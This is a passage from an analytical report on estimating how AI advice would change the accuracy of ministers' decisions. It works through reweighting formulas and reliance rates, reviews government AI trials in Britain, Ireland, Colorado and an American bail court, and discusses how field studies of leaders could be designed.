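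Leaders sometimes keep the circle small to protect themselves from their own bureaucracy, as well as for security. Jost (2024), in *Bureaucracies at War*, argues that the institutions that inform leaders best also give the bureaucracy power to punish those leaders. Many leaders therefore do without such institutions and are more likely to misjudge their chances in a war. A chatbot might appeal to these leaders because it supplies information and cannot resign in protest. If a leader used one in place of advisers, no officials would filter the advice, and experiments on people alone with an AI would apply more directly to that leader than to an ordinary cabinet.

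## Estimating how much of a laboratory effect would remain

Suppose an experiment finds that AI advice raises the share of right answers by ten percentage points. An official who has considered the sample, the stakes, the politics and how the advice reaches ministers will probably expect a smaller effect in a cabinet, but that could mean eight points or none. To calculate an estimate, the official has to write down every assumption and can then see which ones change the answer. The calculation can't settle how large the effect would be, because nobody has measured most of its inputs for ministers.

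### Reweighting the sample

If an effect differs between groups of people, and the experiment included every group found in the target, the estimate for the target is

sum over groups of (effect in the group × the group's share of the target)

Suppose AI advice raises accuracy by 12 points among novices and 2 points among experts. In an experiment whose sample is 80% novices, the average gain will be 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10 points. For a cabinet made up entirely of experts, the estimated gain is 2 points.

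Deciding which group a minister belongs to is harder than the arithmetic. A health minister may be an expert in politics but a novice in epidemiology. If the effect depends on knowledge of flu, the minister counts as a novice and the estimate is 12 points, more than the experiment reported. If it depends on experience of weighing advice, the minister counts as an expert and the estimate is 2 points. The experiment can help readers choose between these estimates only if the researchers measured both traits and reported the effect separately for each group.

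### When nobody like the target took part

Reweighting also requires an effect estimate for every group in the target population. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) states that a trial must include every type of person in that population, as far as type affects the result. An experiment without office-holders does not meet this condition, so it provides no estimate for them. Researchers can check for this gap, but according to *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (2019), they cannot use their data to test the other assumption they need, that similar people would respond similarly in the target population.

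Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, deliberately created such a gap. They used data from a trial in which people were offered, by text message, either a self-sampling kit for sexually transmitted infections or a test at a walk-in clinic. Among the men, 53% of those offered a kit took a test within six weeks, compared with 21% of those offered the clinic. The researchers removed all the women from the data and tried to estimate the effect for a simulated group of patients, 57% of them women. Because they still had the women's results, they could check their estimates.

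The paper compared three remedies. The first narrowed the target to men, much as a ministry might limit a claim to its flu analysts. The second assumed that women respond as men do, which is like assuming that holding office makes no difference. Both overestimated the effect for the whole group because the kits worked better for men. The third kept the estimate for men and added an explicitly assumed adjustment for women, with a range around it. This estimate was nearly right, though less precise, when the adjustment was based on accurate information, but it was too high again when the adjustment was in the wrong direction.

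Zivich and colleagues argue that leaving the missing group out amounts to assuming an adjustment of exactly zero, which is a stronger claim than an assumed adjustment, though it may look more rigorous. In the cabinet example, an official might assume that holding office could shift the experts' 2-point effect by up to four points either way, giving a range from −2 to 6. An official who assumed nothing would have to accept a range from −100 to +100, since in principle the advice could turn every minister's answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Nearly all the precision of the narrower range therefore comes from the official's judgement, and anyone who reports that range should say so.

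### When advice contradicts the leader's first view

Reweighting treats the effect as a single number, so it cannot show how the effect would change if a minister followed advice less often than a student does, or if officials passed on only half of the advice. To estimate those changes, the official making the estimate has to break the effect into parts.

Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether the coming flu season will be severe. If the advice contradicts the leader's first view, exactly one of them is right. The change in accuracy in these cases is

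p × r − (1 − p) × s

where p is how often the advice is right, r is how often the leader follows right advice, and s is how often the leader follows wrong advice. The first half of the formula counts the errors that the advice corrects, and the second half counts the right views that it spoils. Multiplying the result by the share of decisions in which the two disagree gives the change across all decisions, provided that leaders keep their view when the advice agrees with it.

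Every input in this table is an assumption.

| | Favourable case | Cautious case | Cautious case, unfamiliar problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions with disagreement | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Advice right (p) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Right advice followed (r) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wrong advice followed (s) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Errors corrected in 10,000 decisions | 1,050 | 525 | 375 |
| Right views spoiled in 10,000 decisions | 180 | 270 | 450 |
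| Change in accuracy | +8.7 points | +2.6 points | −0.8 points |

In the favourable case, the leader and the AI disagree 3,000 times. The AI is right in 2,100 of these cases, and the leader follows it in half of them, correcting 1,050 errors. The AI is wrong in the other 900, and the leader follows it in a fifth of them, adding 180 errors. In the cautious case, the leader resists unwelcome advice even when it is right and is somewhat easier to mislead, so the gain is only 2.6 points. If only half the advice reaches that leader intact, the gain falls to 1.3 points, about 15% of the gain in the favourable case.

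Halving the gain assumes that officials fail to pass on right and wrong advice equally often, and that a leader who receives no advice keeps their initial view. Either assumption could be wrong. If specialists pass on 60% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong, the gain in the cautious case is 2.3 points. If a private office reverses those rates, perhaps because the right advice is politically awkward, the gain disappears.

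### Which inputs researchers have measured

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent formula and provides the best measurements of p, r and s. It reanalyses ten datasets covering 1,229 people, including dermatologists, doctors who perform colonoscopies and members of the public recruited online, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. The AI was right in 77% of all cases but in only about 62% of the disagreements, so using a system's overall accuracy as p may overstate the benefit.

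On average, people followed right advice in 34% of disagreements and wrong advice in 20%. The formula turns these rates into a gain of about 4.5 points, but the paper's direct comparisons of people with and without AI imply about 3. Part of the difference may come from four datasets in which different people answered with and without the AI, so the researchers had to infer how often people changed their minds. Both figures are well below the 8.7 points of the favourable case, before any allowance for politics or officials.

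Other studies show how much r and s vary. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), professional tutors gave wrong answers in 66% of the cases where an AI label was wrong, compared with 76% for online participants. This suggests that s is lower among professionals, as did the comparison of West Point cadets with the public, but these percentages also include people who would have been wrong without the AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from two AI systems. The teams switched to the right answer 82% of the time when both systems gave it, but 45% of the time when the systems disagreed. So r may differ between a minister who consults one chatbot and a minister who consults two.

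Papers often report r and s under other names. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes two measures from Schemmer and colleagues: relative AI reliance, which is r, and relative self-reliance, which is 1 − s.

No one has measured r or s for ministers. The share of advice that reaches a leader intact and the share of cabinet decisions in which the leader and the AI would disagree are also guesses. A department that tests its AI system can estimate part of p by comparing the system's answers with its officials' first views. But the p in the formula depends on the minister's own first views, which few ministers write down.

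A ministry can also change r and s by changing its procedure. Berger and colleagues tested an arrangement in which one person and the AI answer independently and, if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where the AI was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. With these figures the formula gives a gain of about 8 points, despite the higher s, because the AI was right more often than wrong. A health minister could copy this by asking an epidemiologist for a view before showing them the forecast. However, the method depends on people who can do the task. It did worse than some forms of AI advice with explanations at spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were barely better than chance.

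### Which input reverses the sign

Changing the share of decisions with disagreement makes the effect larger or smaller but cannot turn a gain into a loss. Losing right and wrong advice equally on the way to the leader cannot do so either. The sign depends on the other three inputs, and advice helps only if

p > s ÷ (r + s)

In the cautious case, the threshold is about 0.55. The effect turns negative on unfamiliar problems because the assumed p drops from 0.7 to 0.5, which is below the threshold. With p at 0.7, r would have to fall from 0.25 to below 0.13, or s rise from 0.3 to above 0.58, before the advice did harm. In this example, p is therefore the input most likely to reverse the sign of the effect.

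On a question with two answers, p is above one half exactly when the AI is more accurate than the leader. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the leader is right 95% of the time, p is below one half. It is therefore hard to tell whether p is above one half on unfamiliar problems, where both the AI and the leader may be less accurate.

Some evidence suggests that p can be low on hard questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence test items that a combined system had passed to people. The AI was right on only 46 (38%), and people who saw its outputs adopted wrong answers more often than not. The items were difficult by design, and the 38% covers all of them, including any on which the person and the AI agreed. The assistance also did not clearly make people less accurate. One form of it raised accuracy by 17 points on the items the AI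 got right and made no significant difference on the rest. A low p is therefore a reason to expect less from AI advice, but it does not prove that the advice would do harm.

The negative result in the table also depends on a guess that s is higher than r, meaning that the leader follows wrong advice more readily than right advice. This might be true of a minister who dislikes accurate forecasts for political reasons, but on average Berger's participants followed right advice more readily. With their r and s, advice would still help unless p fell below about 0.37.

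### Reporting a range or only a direction

An official can express this uncertainty as a range by choosing a plausible low and high value for each input and calculating the result for every combination. Suppose p lies between 0.5 and 0.7, r between 0.25 and 0.5, and s between 0.2 and 0.3, with 30% disagreement and between half and all of the advice arriving intact. The best combination gives a gain of 8.7 points and the worst a loss of 0.8. The official could then write: "We expect a gain of about 1 point, but our assumptions allow anything from a loss of 1 to a gain of 9. The result depends most on whether the system is more accurate than the minister."

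A different official could choose different limits and get a different range, so this range is not a confidence interval and has no 95% guarantee. Its extremes may also be unlikely, because they combine a high r with a low s or the reverse, and r and s often rise together. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), changing how the AI presented its advice raised the share of right advice that people followed from 68% to 77%, and the share of wrong advice they followed from 56% to 64%. (These shares include cases where people already agreed with the AI.) Zivich and colleagues give unlikely values less influence by drawing the assumed values at random thousands of times and reporting the spread of results.

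Sometimes the official should claim only the direction of the effect, not its size. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) describes Egami and Hartman's framework, which treats generalising the size of an effect and generalising its sign as separate tasks. A claim about direction is reasonable if every plausible combination of inputs gives the same sign. Under the formula, the effect is positive whatever the exact values if three conditions hold: the AI is more accurate than the leader, the leader follows right advice at least as often as wrong advice, and officials don't lose more of the right advice than the wrong. A department with a well-tested flu model might be able to defend the first two conditions. For a new virus it probably could not defend the first, and with a range that crosses zero it should claim neither a size nor a direction.

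The size of the remaining effect also matters for research, because detecting a gain of 1.3 points would take a far larger study than detecting one of 8.7 points.

### What the formula leaves out

Many cabinet decisions have no agreed right answer. Ministers may accept the same forecast but disagree about whether to protect care homes or schools first because they differ about what matters more, so p has no meaning for that choice. Advice can still influence such choices. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI advice influenced people's moral judgements even when the advice was inconsistent. The formula would leave out this influence, although it might be the AI's most important effect.

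The formula also fixes the options in advance. Suppose the minister is choosing between two million and four million doses, and a chatbot suggests buying two million now with a right to buy more in October. If this suggestion is better than both original options, the benefit could be much larger than any gain from choosing between those two. The suggestion could also sound plausible but be something no manufacturer would accept. Experiments that score a choice between fixed answers provide no estimate of either possibility.

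Finally, the formula counts one government's answers and ignores how others react. A rival state, unlike flu, might change its behaviour because a minister has a better forecast. If AI advice leads a prime minister to mobilise troops earlier, the rival may mobilise too, and the original forecast may no longer be right. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used AI models as the opponents in simulated nuclear crises and found systematic differences between them, which suggests that the course of a crisis could depend on which systems the two sides use. No human leaders made the decisions in those simulations, so the results cannot be used to correct the formula. For a decision about war, an official should treat even a carefully calculated gain in accuracy as an estimate of how much better the leader answers a question, and should estimate the effect on the conflict separately.

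## Reading the field trials already run in government

Trials inside governments can be used to check estimates that rest on assumed inputs. A field experiment is a randomised comparison of people doing their real work. Of the best-known government trials, only one, on a judge's bail decisions, fully meets this definition. British departments tried an AI assistant on real work but did not randomly assign the employees they compared. Researchers in Ireland and Colorado randomly assigned AI help, but they tested it on set exercises and old cases. Of the work studied, the judge's decisions are the closest to those of a cabinet, and the British office work is the furthest from them.

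### Copilot in the British civil service

In the last three months of 2024, 20,000 British government employees had access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Excel. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, and that 82% would not want to go back to working without it.

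The Government Digital Service's estimate that Copilot saved 26 minutes a day comes from a survey with 7,115 responses, not from timing people's work. Respondents chose a range for their daily saving, and the service took the middle of each range, counting "more than an hour" as 60 minutes. It had no comparison group of employees without Copilot. Respondents also seem to have been keener on Copilot than other licence holders. Only 2% of them had not used it at all, while about 20% of all licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If that inactive 20% saved nothing, the average for all licence holders would be about 21 minutes, even if every survey answer was accurate.

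The Government Digital Service acknowledged that people had estimated their own time savings and that it could not establish how they used the time they saved. In a written statement, *AI in Government* (UK Parliament, 2025), a minister nevertheless called the methodology "robust". A large survey reduces the effect of chance, but if most people overestimate how much time a new tool saves, collecting 7,000 answers instead of 70 will not correct the error.

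Two departments later looked more closely at how much time Copilot saved. The Department for Business and Trade, in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), analysed diaries from 300 licence holders, who recorded how long each task took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The department then adjusted for outputs that nobody used and for tasks that people attempted only because they had Copilot. This cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6, and on brainstorming from 2.1 to 0.5. The saving on drafting documents fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3.

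The department also watched six Copilot users and five non-users do set tasks. The users took 25 minutes to analyse a spreadsheet and scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the non-users took 21 minutes and scored 2.7. When summarising reports, the users were faster (13 minutes against 42) and more accurate (4 against 2.5). These groups are far too small to settle anything, but the spreadsheet result is a reason to doubt the time savings that people reported in their diaries for the same kind of work.

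In the diaries, 72% of respondents said they were satisfied with Copilot. The Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that the time saved had made anyone more productive, though it had collected little data on the question. It had given about 30% of its licences to randomly chosen staff and could have compared them with similar staff who were not chosen, but it collected diaries only from licence holders.

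The Department for Work and Pensions, in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), did survey a large comparison group of 2,535 non-users alongside 1,716 users. It estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day, but this measures something different from the 26 minutes. The 19 is about the average of separate estimates for eight tasks, which ranged from 9 minutes on meeting notes to 26 on searching for information. Someone who did all eight tasks every day would apparently save more than two and a half hours, which is hard to believe.

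The estimate also depends heavily on one adjustment. It was 10 to 12 minutes before the department adjusted for people's interest in AI, and 19 minutes afterward. The department's explanation is that people who are keen on AI would spend longer on these tasks without Copilot. That is possible, but the survey asked about interest in AI after users had had Copilot for months. If Copilot had made them more interested, the adjustment could have distorted the result. The department also measured only how satisfied people were with their own work, not its quality.

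For a cabinet, the average results matter less than the results for people who advise ministers. Policy teams told the Government Digital Service that Copilot struggled with nuance and with sources containing contrasting opinions, and staff in legal and policy roles at the Department for Business and Trade found it less suitable for their work. Senior civil servants were also less likely than middle grades to agree that it had benefits (about 45% compared with 55%). A submission on flu vaccine has to reconcile the views of doctors, accountants and lawyers, so the people who write it may gain less from Copilot than the average office worker.

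### Two tasks at Ireland's central bank

In *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context*, Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) had people other than the users judge the work. They ran a preregistered experiment with 143 staff of the Central Bank of Ireland, about 7% of its workforce. Each participant chose one of two tasks about an insurance company of the kind the bank regulates. The researchers then randomly gave some of them a tool built on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

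One group of participants answered twelve questions about an insurer's published report. The other found 40 figures in a large dataset.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents: quality of answers (out of 4) | 1.89 | 2.21 |
| Documents: minutes taken | 50 | 33 |
| Data: correct figures (out of 40) | 36.5 | 32.3 |
| Data: minutes taken | 32.5 | 33.5 |

On the documents task, AI raised quality by 17% and cut the time by 34%. On the data task, it lowered quality by 12% and did not significantly change the time. Participants worked unsupervised and reported their own times, and about a quarter of those who started dropped out.

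The people who chose the data task were often data professionals, and 49 of the 67 had scored full marks on a similar test without AI. They had little room to improve with the tool and could easily do worse by relying on it. Some left an important word, such as "ratio", out of their request and received the wrong figure.

The gain on documents may come partly from how the graders scored the answers. Two of the questions could be answered with just "yes" or "no", and 35% of the control group did so on one and 25% on the other, earning 0 or 1 out of 4. Fewer than 5% of AI users gave such short answers, because the tool wrote longer ones. The AI users may therefore have scored higher on these questions without understanding the report any better.

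They also did worse when an answer had to draw on the whole report. When asked for a succinct description of the insurer's business, they scored 1.10 on average, compared with 1.93 for the control group. A senior official's task of cutting a long draft to two pages is much more like this than like looking up who sits on a committee.

### Benefit examiners in Colorado

When someone in Colorado claims unemployment benefit, an examiner has to establish why the job ended, often by sending questions to the worker and the former employer. Magesh, Martin and colleagues built a tool at Stanford that suggests topics for these questions and drafts them (*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, 2026). Eight examiners tested it on 200 past claims in a separate computer system, so their mistakes could not harm anyone. Each examiner used the tool in alternate weeks and was randomly assigned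 to start with or without it. Six of the agency's quality reviewers and managers then compared the drafts without knowing which ones had been written with the tool.

The reviewers had no clear preference between the drafts that the eight examiners wrote with the tool and those they wrote without it. The tool also didn't save time, as the average difference was four seconds per draft. Yet all eight examiners rated it useful, and the reviewers preferred its unedited drafts to the questions the agency had originally sent about the claims, by 54% to 31%. An agency with only these last two results would probably have bought the tool.

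The comparison with old records was misleading because the examiners' unaided drafts were also better than the questions the agency had sent, with reviewers preferring them by 56% to 26%. Magesh and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The examiners in the trial may have been more expert than average. They had no backlog of waiting claims, and the test system set out the facts more conveniently. They may also have taken more care because they knew they were in a trial (the Hawthorne effect). If the old questions deserved 5 out of 10 and the trial drafts deserved 7 with or without AI, a comparison between them would credit the tool with two points that came from the conditions of the trial.

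The examiners' ratings were misleading for a different reason. They saw the tool produce a draft within seconds but had no way to compare it with the draft they would have written without it. They then spent the time they had saved on editing, and sent only 22% of the tool's drafts unchanged. Even among the examiners, only half thought the tool saved time.

With only eight examiners, the trial could have missed a real effect, but its result for time is still fairly informative. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a margin of error of about 40 seconds either way, so the tool is unlikely to have saved more than a minute per draft. The result for quality is less certain. Two examiners thought the tool often suggested topics they would have missed, and both wrote clearly better questions with it. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the tool could therefore help weaker examiners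 catch up, but two people are too few to show this.

The tool used a small version of Llama 3, a model Meta released in 2024, because the claims data could not leave the agency's own system. A larger model might have done better. But a cabinet office with secret papers would face a similar restriction, so in this respect the trial may be a more realistic guide than an experiment on the best available model.

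### Risk scores and a judge's bail decisions

American courts were using statistical risk scores before chatbots were available. After an arrest, a judge may impose cash bail, which requires the defendant to put up money to go free until trial. A risk score predicts how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyse their own trial of such a score, which the judge saw only in randomly selected cases. The judge was deciding real cases and would have been publicly answerable for a bad decision.

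It is hard to tell whether a bail decision was right. A mistake is visible when the judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when the judge imposes cash bail on someone who would have behaved well without it. Researchers can get round this problem with random assignment, as an invented example with 1,000 cases in each group can show.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
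|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 700 | 700 |
| Of these, behaved well | 560 | 580 |
| Of these, committed a crime | 140 | 120 |
| Cash bail imposed | 300 | 300 |

Because the two groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. With the score, the judge released 20 more of these people, and so must have imposed cash bail on about 20 fewer of them. Together with the 20 crimes avoided, this means the score prevented about 40 mistakes, although nobody knows which of the 300 people did not need cash bail.

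In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Imai and colleagues had earlier analyzed preliminary data from the trial and found that the score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that replacing the judge with the score, or with a large language model, would have made the decisions less accurate. The formula in the previous section implies that an adviser less accurate than the judge does harm if the judge follows its right and wrong advice equally often, so the score's failure to help is not surprising.

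This was one judge, and others might respond differently. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in criminal justice, concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that researchers know little about how judges' responses vary with the person and the circumstances. Albright's finding that an algorithm's lenient recommendations swayed Kentucky judges does not necessarily conflict, because it concerned marginal cases. A score could influence cases where a judge is undecided and still barely change decisions on average.

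Of all the participants in these trials, the judge most resembles a minister in rank and accountability. The judge also saw the score without officials filtering it first, much as a minister sees a chatbot's answer. But the judge had decided the same kind of question many times, while a health minister may be ordering vaccine for the first time.

### Satisfaction, time and quality

| Trial | Users' opinion | Time | Quality of the work |
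|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 82% would not go back | 26 minutes a day saved, by users' estimates | Users' opinions only |
| Department for Business and Trade | 72% satisfied | Savings on most tasks in diaries; mixed when observed | Better summaries and worse spreadsheets, among 11 people |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 65% more fulfilled at work | 19 minutes saved, by users' estimates | Users' opinions only |
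| Fitzpatrick and colleagues | 66% of users surveyed found it effective | 34% less on documents; no clear change on data | Up 17% on documents; down 12% on data |
| Magesh and colleagues | All eight found it useful | No clear change, as recorded by software | No clear change |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | – | – | No improvement in accuracy |

Most users liked the AI in every trial that measured satisfaction, whether or not the quality of their work improved. A government can therefore learn almost nothing about decision quality from a satisfaction survey, though it may predict whether staff will keep using the tool. The evidence that AI saves time is also weaker than it looks, because the largest trials relied on users' estimates and the software in Colorado recorded no clear saving.

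Saving time could still improve decisions indirectly. An analyst who finishes reading a report 17 minutes early might use the time to check the flu model's past errors. Among users at the Department for Work and Pensions who reported saving time, 89% used it for other work and around 60% for improving the quality of their work. But these figures are again self-reported, and nobody has tracked whether the saved time led to better decisions.

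### Where the trials and the laboratory disagree

As in the laboratory, results in the trials depended on the task. At the central bank, AI helped people answer questions about documents but led them to make more errors with data, so an average of the two results would have misrepresented both. The trials also showed little sign that people accepted AI output uncritically. The Colorado examiners edited most of the drafts, and the reviewers thought the edits improved them. However, the researchers did not plant errors in the drafts, so the trial cannot show how many a tired examiner would have missed.

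The laboratory and government results disagree most clearly on whether people do better with AI help than alone. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people did better with AI help on average. In government, only one of the four randomised comparisons, the central bank's documents task, showed a gain. The data task showed a loss, and the examiners and the judge showed no clear change. Four comparisons cannot overturn hundreds of laboratory results, but they are a reason to expect less benefit from AI help when experienced staff do familiar work.

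The results for the examiners and the judge fit especially poorly with the laboratory finding that people who are better than the AI improve further with its help. The examiners wrote better drafts unaided than the tool did, and the judge was more accurate than the score, yet neither clearly improved with AI help.

One possible reason is that the AI gave them little new information. Magesh and colleagues trained their tool on questions written by some of the agency's most experienced examiners, so it may have suggested roughly what a good examiner would have asked. The judge may likewise have already seen most of the facts behind the risk score in the file. If this explanation is right, the disappointing results apply best to AI that imitates the expert it is helping. They would be a poor guide to a flu forecast, which gives a minister the result of a calculation the minister could not do.

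### Why cases are easier to study than cabinet decisions

Bail and benefit decisions are easier to study than cabinet decisions because officials make many more of them. A court can assign hundreds of cases to each group in a field trial within a few years. A health minister orders flu vaccine once a year, so a ten-year trial would produce five orders made with an AI forecast and five without. Several ministers would probably have held the post by then, and one severe winter could decide the result.

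Researchers can also define an error in a bail case, at least roughly, and observe many of the outcomes within months. They can calculate the hidden errors only because chance creates two large, similar groups, and a single vaccine order has no equivalent.

Bail cases are also largely independent, because one defendant's release seldom changes what happens to the next. Cabinet decisions affect each other through money, political favours and precedent. A minister who bought too much vaccine on a model's advice last year will remember it this year, even if this year's decision is randomly assigned to the group without AI.

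In Colorado, the researchers could give each old claim to four examiners, two with the tool and two without, and compare their drafts. They could not do the same with cabinet decisions, because a government has only one cabinet and its members already know how past events, such as last winter's, turned out.

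## Designing field studies of leaders and their offices

Most predictions about how ministers would use AI advice rest on guesses that a study of real offices could replace. But a study that gave a cabinet AI advice on a randomly chosen half of its decisions would fail, mainly because no cabinet makes enough decisions to compare the two halves reliably.

### How many decisions a trial would need

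Suppose ministers get 60% of checkable questions right without AI. The number of decisions the trial needs in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × b(1 − b) ÷ d²

where b is the accuracy without AI (0.6) and d is the gain the trial is meant to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size.

Under the favourable assumptions used earlier, AI advice adds 8.7 percentage points, so the trial needs about 500 independent decisions per group. Under the cautious assumptions, with half the advice lost before it reaches the leader, the gain is 1.3 points and the trial needs about 22,300 per group. A cabinet that made 200 suitable decisions a year would need five years to detect the larger gain and 223 years for the smaller one.

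Decisions by the same minister are not fully independent. A trial that assigns whole offices to AI or no AI therefore needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many decisions as it would if they were independent, where m is the number of decisions per office and ρ is how strongly decisions in the same office resemble each other. With 20 decisions per office and a ρ of only 0.05, it needs nearly twice as many. Detecting the 8.7-point gain would then take about 49 offices in each group, far more than a typical cabinet has.

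If half the ministers who receive the advice ignore it, the average effect halves and the trial needs four times as many decisions, because the required number is inversely proportional to d². The same happens if half the ministers without the tool hear its forecasts from colleagues. Secrecy may also keep researchers from seeing the advice, the decision or both. Some outcomes also take longer to appear than a government lasts. A cabinet that approves a railway will probably be out of office, and its AI system obsolete, before the line opens.

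### Field experiments on mayors and councillors

Researchers have avoided some of these obstacles by studying many small governments at once, though in studies that did not involve AI. In late 2016, 1,818 Brazilian mayors about to begin new terms attended a convention in Brasília. Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of them to a 45-minute session on research into reminder letters, which prompt people to pay their taxes on time. About 38% of those invited attended.

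Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and reached someone in 81% of them. Attending the session raised the use of reminders by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, from a rate of 31.7% in the control group. The confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points, so the result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

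Other details make the finding more believable. The estimates were similar whether mayors or tax officials answered, and the officials had less reason to please the researchers. The session had no detectable effect on the use of online purchasing, which it had not covered. Tax officials in the invited municipalities also had more accurate beliefs about the letters, which suggests that mayors had passed the information on.

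Reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, so the study probably shows the effect of research where it is most persuasive. Some mayors may have changed policy just because they learned that such letters existed. Even so, the experiment measured a reported change in policy more than a year later, which is much closer to a cabinet decision than an on-screen rating is.

For *Encouraging politicians to act on climate*, Pereira, Giger and colleagues (2025) worked with an Oxford University programme that was inviting local politicians in six Western countries to a webinar on cutting emissions. They randomly varied whether the invitation came from a climate scientist or a fellow councillor. The programme wrote to 21,932 email addresses, and 5,298 recipients in 1,651 local governments opened the message. To limit contact between groups, the researchers gave everyone in the same local government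 the same version.

In one study, European politicians were 2.3 percentage points more likely to click on a link when the invitation came from a scientist. American politicians were 4.2 points less likely, though the American difference could be due to chance. Nineteen days later, the sender made no detectable difference to whether politicians clicked on a link to commit their town to net zero emissions. A study that recorded only whether ministers opened an AI forecast could therefore find an effect that does not extend to their decisions.

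Pereira and colleagues had planned to measure attendance and actual pledges, but many politicians registered from other email accounts or had staff register for them, and the organisation that ran the pledge website did not supply the dates of the pledges. Researchers who study ministers should arrange access to the outcome data before the study begins.

They also found that telling American politicians how many local people supported climate action had no clear average effect on the politicians' interest, but did make that interest follow local opinion more closely. An AI trial might similarly find no average effect because ministers accept welcome forecasts and reject unwelcome ones. To detect this, researchers would have to record, before showing the forecast, which answer each minister would welcome.

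Pereira and colleagues used a weak intervention, a single email, so that their research would have little influence on policy. A trial on real cabinet decisions cannot avoid such influence, because any effect it detects is a change in what the government did. The best available option is to study a tool the government has already decided to introduce, with researchers choosing only who gets it first. Pereira and colleagues did something similar by attaching their experiment to a webinar that would have happened anyway.

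### The Sri Lankan trial

A trial in Sri Lanka will test an AI tool on officials who write policy. In *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, de Silva et al. (2026) plan to randomly divide about 60 middle-ranking and senior officials into two equal groups. From September 2026 to September 2027, one group will have access to a chat tool that searches and summarises Sri Lankan policy documents and evaluations by international development organisations. The tool links its main findings to their sources so officials can check them.

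The main outcomes are officials' attitudes to evidence and AI, measured by a questionnaire, and their answers to one question about how they use evidence in their work. As a secondary outcome, the researchers will grade the use of evidence in policy documents, following a written manual.

The trial can reliably detect only an effect of 0.73 standard deviations or more. An effect that large would put the average official with the tool above about 77% of those without it. The average gain in the laboratory experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues first pooled was smaller, at 0.64. If the true effect in Sri Lanka were half the laboratory average, the trial would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

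A positive result on the questionnaire would imply almost nothing for ministers, since people usually like AI tools whether or not their work improves. Better use of evidence in the documents would matter more, because it would suggest that AI can improve the material that enters the process. However, a document can cite more studies without reaching a better conclusion, and the trial does not follow the documents through to a minister's decision.

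A null result would imply even less, and it would not be evidence that AI advice fails in government. If the two groups scored exactly the same, the margin of error would still allow an effect of about half a standard deviation either way. The groups might also end up alike because officials seldom opened the tool, or because the control group used free chatbots. Records of which tools each participant used would help distinguish these explanations from a real lack of benefit.

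### Why effects on first use may not last

The Sri Lankan officials in this invented example will have the tool for 13 months, long enough for their habits to change. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes. They propose comparing people with different histories of access at the same moment, which in this example is week 20.

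| Access to the AI | Right answers in week 20 |
|---|---|
| Never | 60% |
| For the first time in week 20 | 68% |
| Every week, including week 20 | 64% |
| Every week until week 20, then withdrawn | 57% |

The immediate effect is the gain on first use, here 8 points (68 − 60). The habituation effect is the change that comes from having used the tool before, here a loss of 4 points (64 − 68). Adding them gives the effect of having had the tool all along, a gain of 4 points. The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it. Here it is a loss of 3 points (57 − 60), so the users have become worse at working alone.

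An initial gain from AI advice can fade because people gradually stop checking the advice, or because they tire of it and ignore it even when it is right. But people who make mistakes with a new tool may learn when to trust it, so a one-afternoon trial could miss a benefit that takes a month to appear.

The simplest design for a single minister is to randomly choose which decisions get advice, but this mixes these effects together. Once a minister has read a forecast for Monday's decision, Tuesday's decision is no longer an unaffected comparison. Wang and Baiocchi show that if users lose trust with every error they see, this design overstates the benefit of permanent access, because participants use the AI only part of the time and so see fewer of its errors.

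Their paper offers mathematics and simulations but no data on officials. It also assumes a system that gives a single recommendation and never changes. Chatbots write long answers and may adapt to the person using them, so the minister and the system could change together. The four comparisons in the table would still make sense, but they would describe changes in both the minister and the system instead of a person getting used to a fixed tool.

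### Giving some offices access before others

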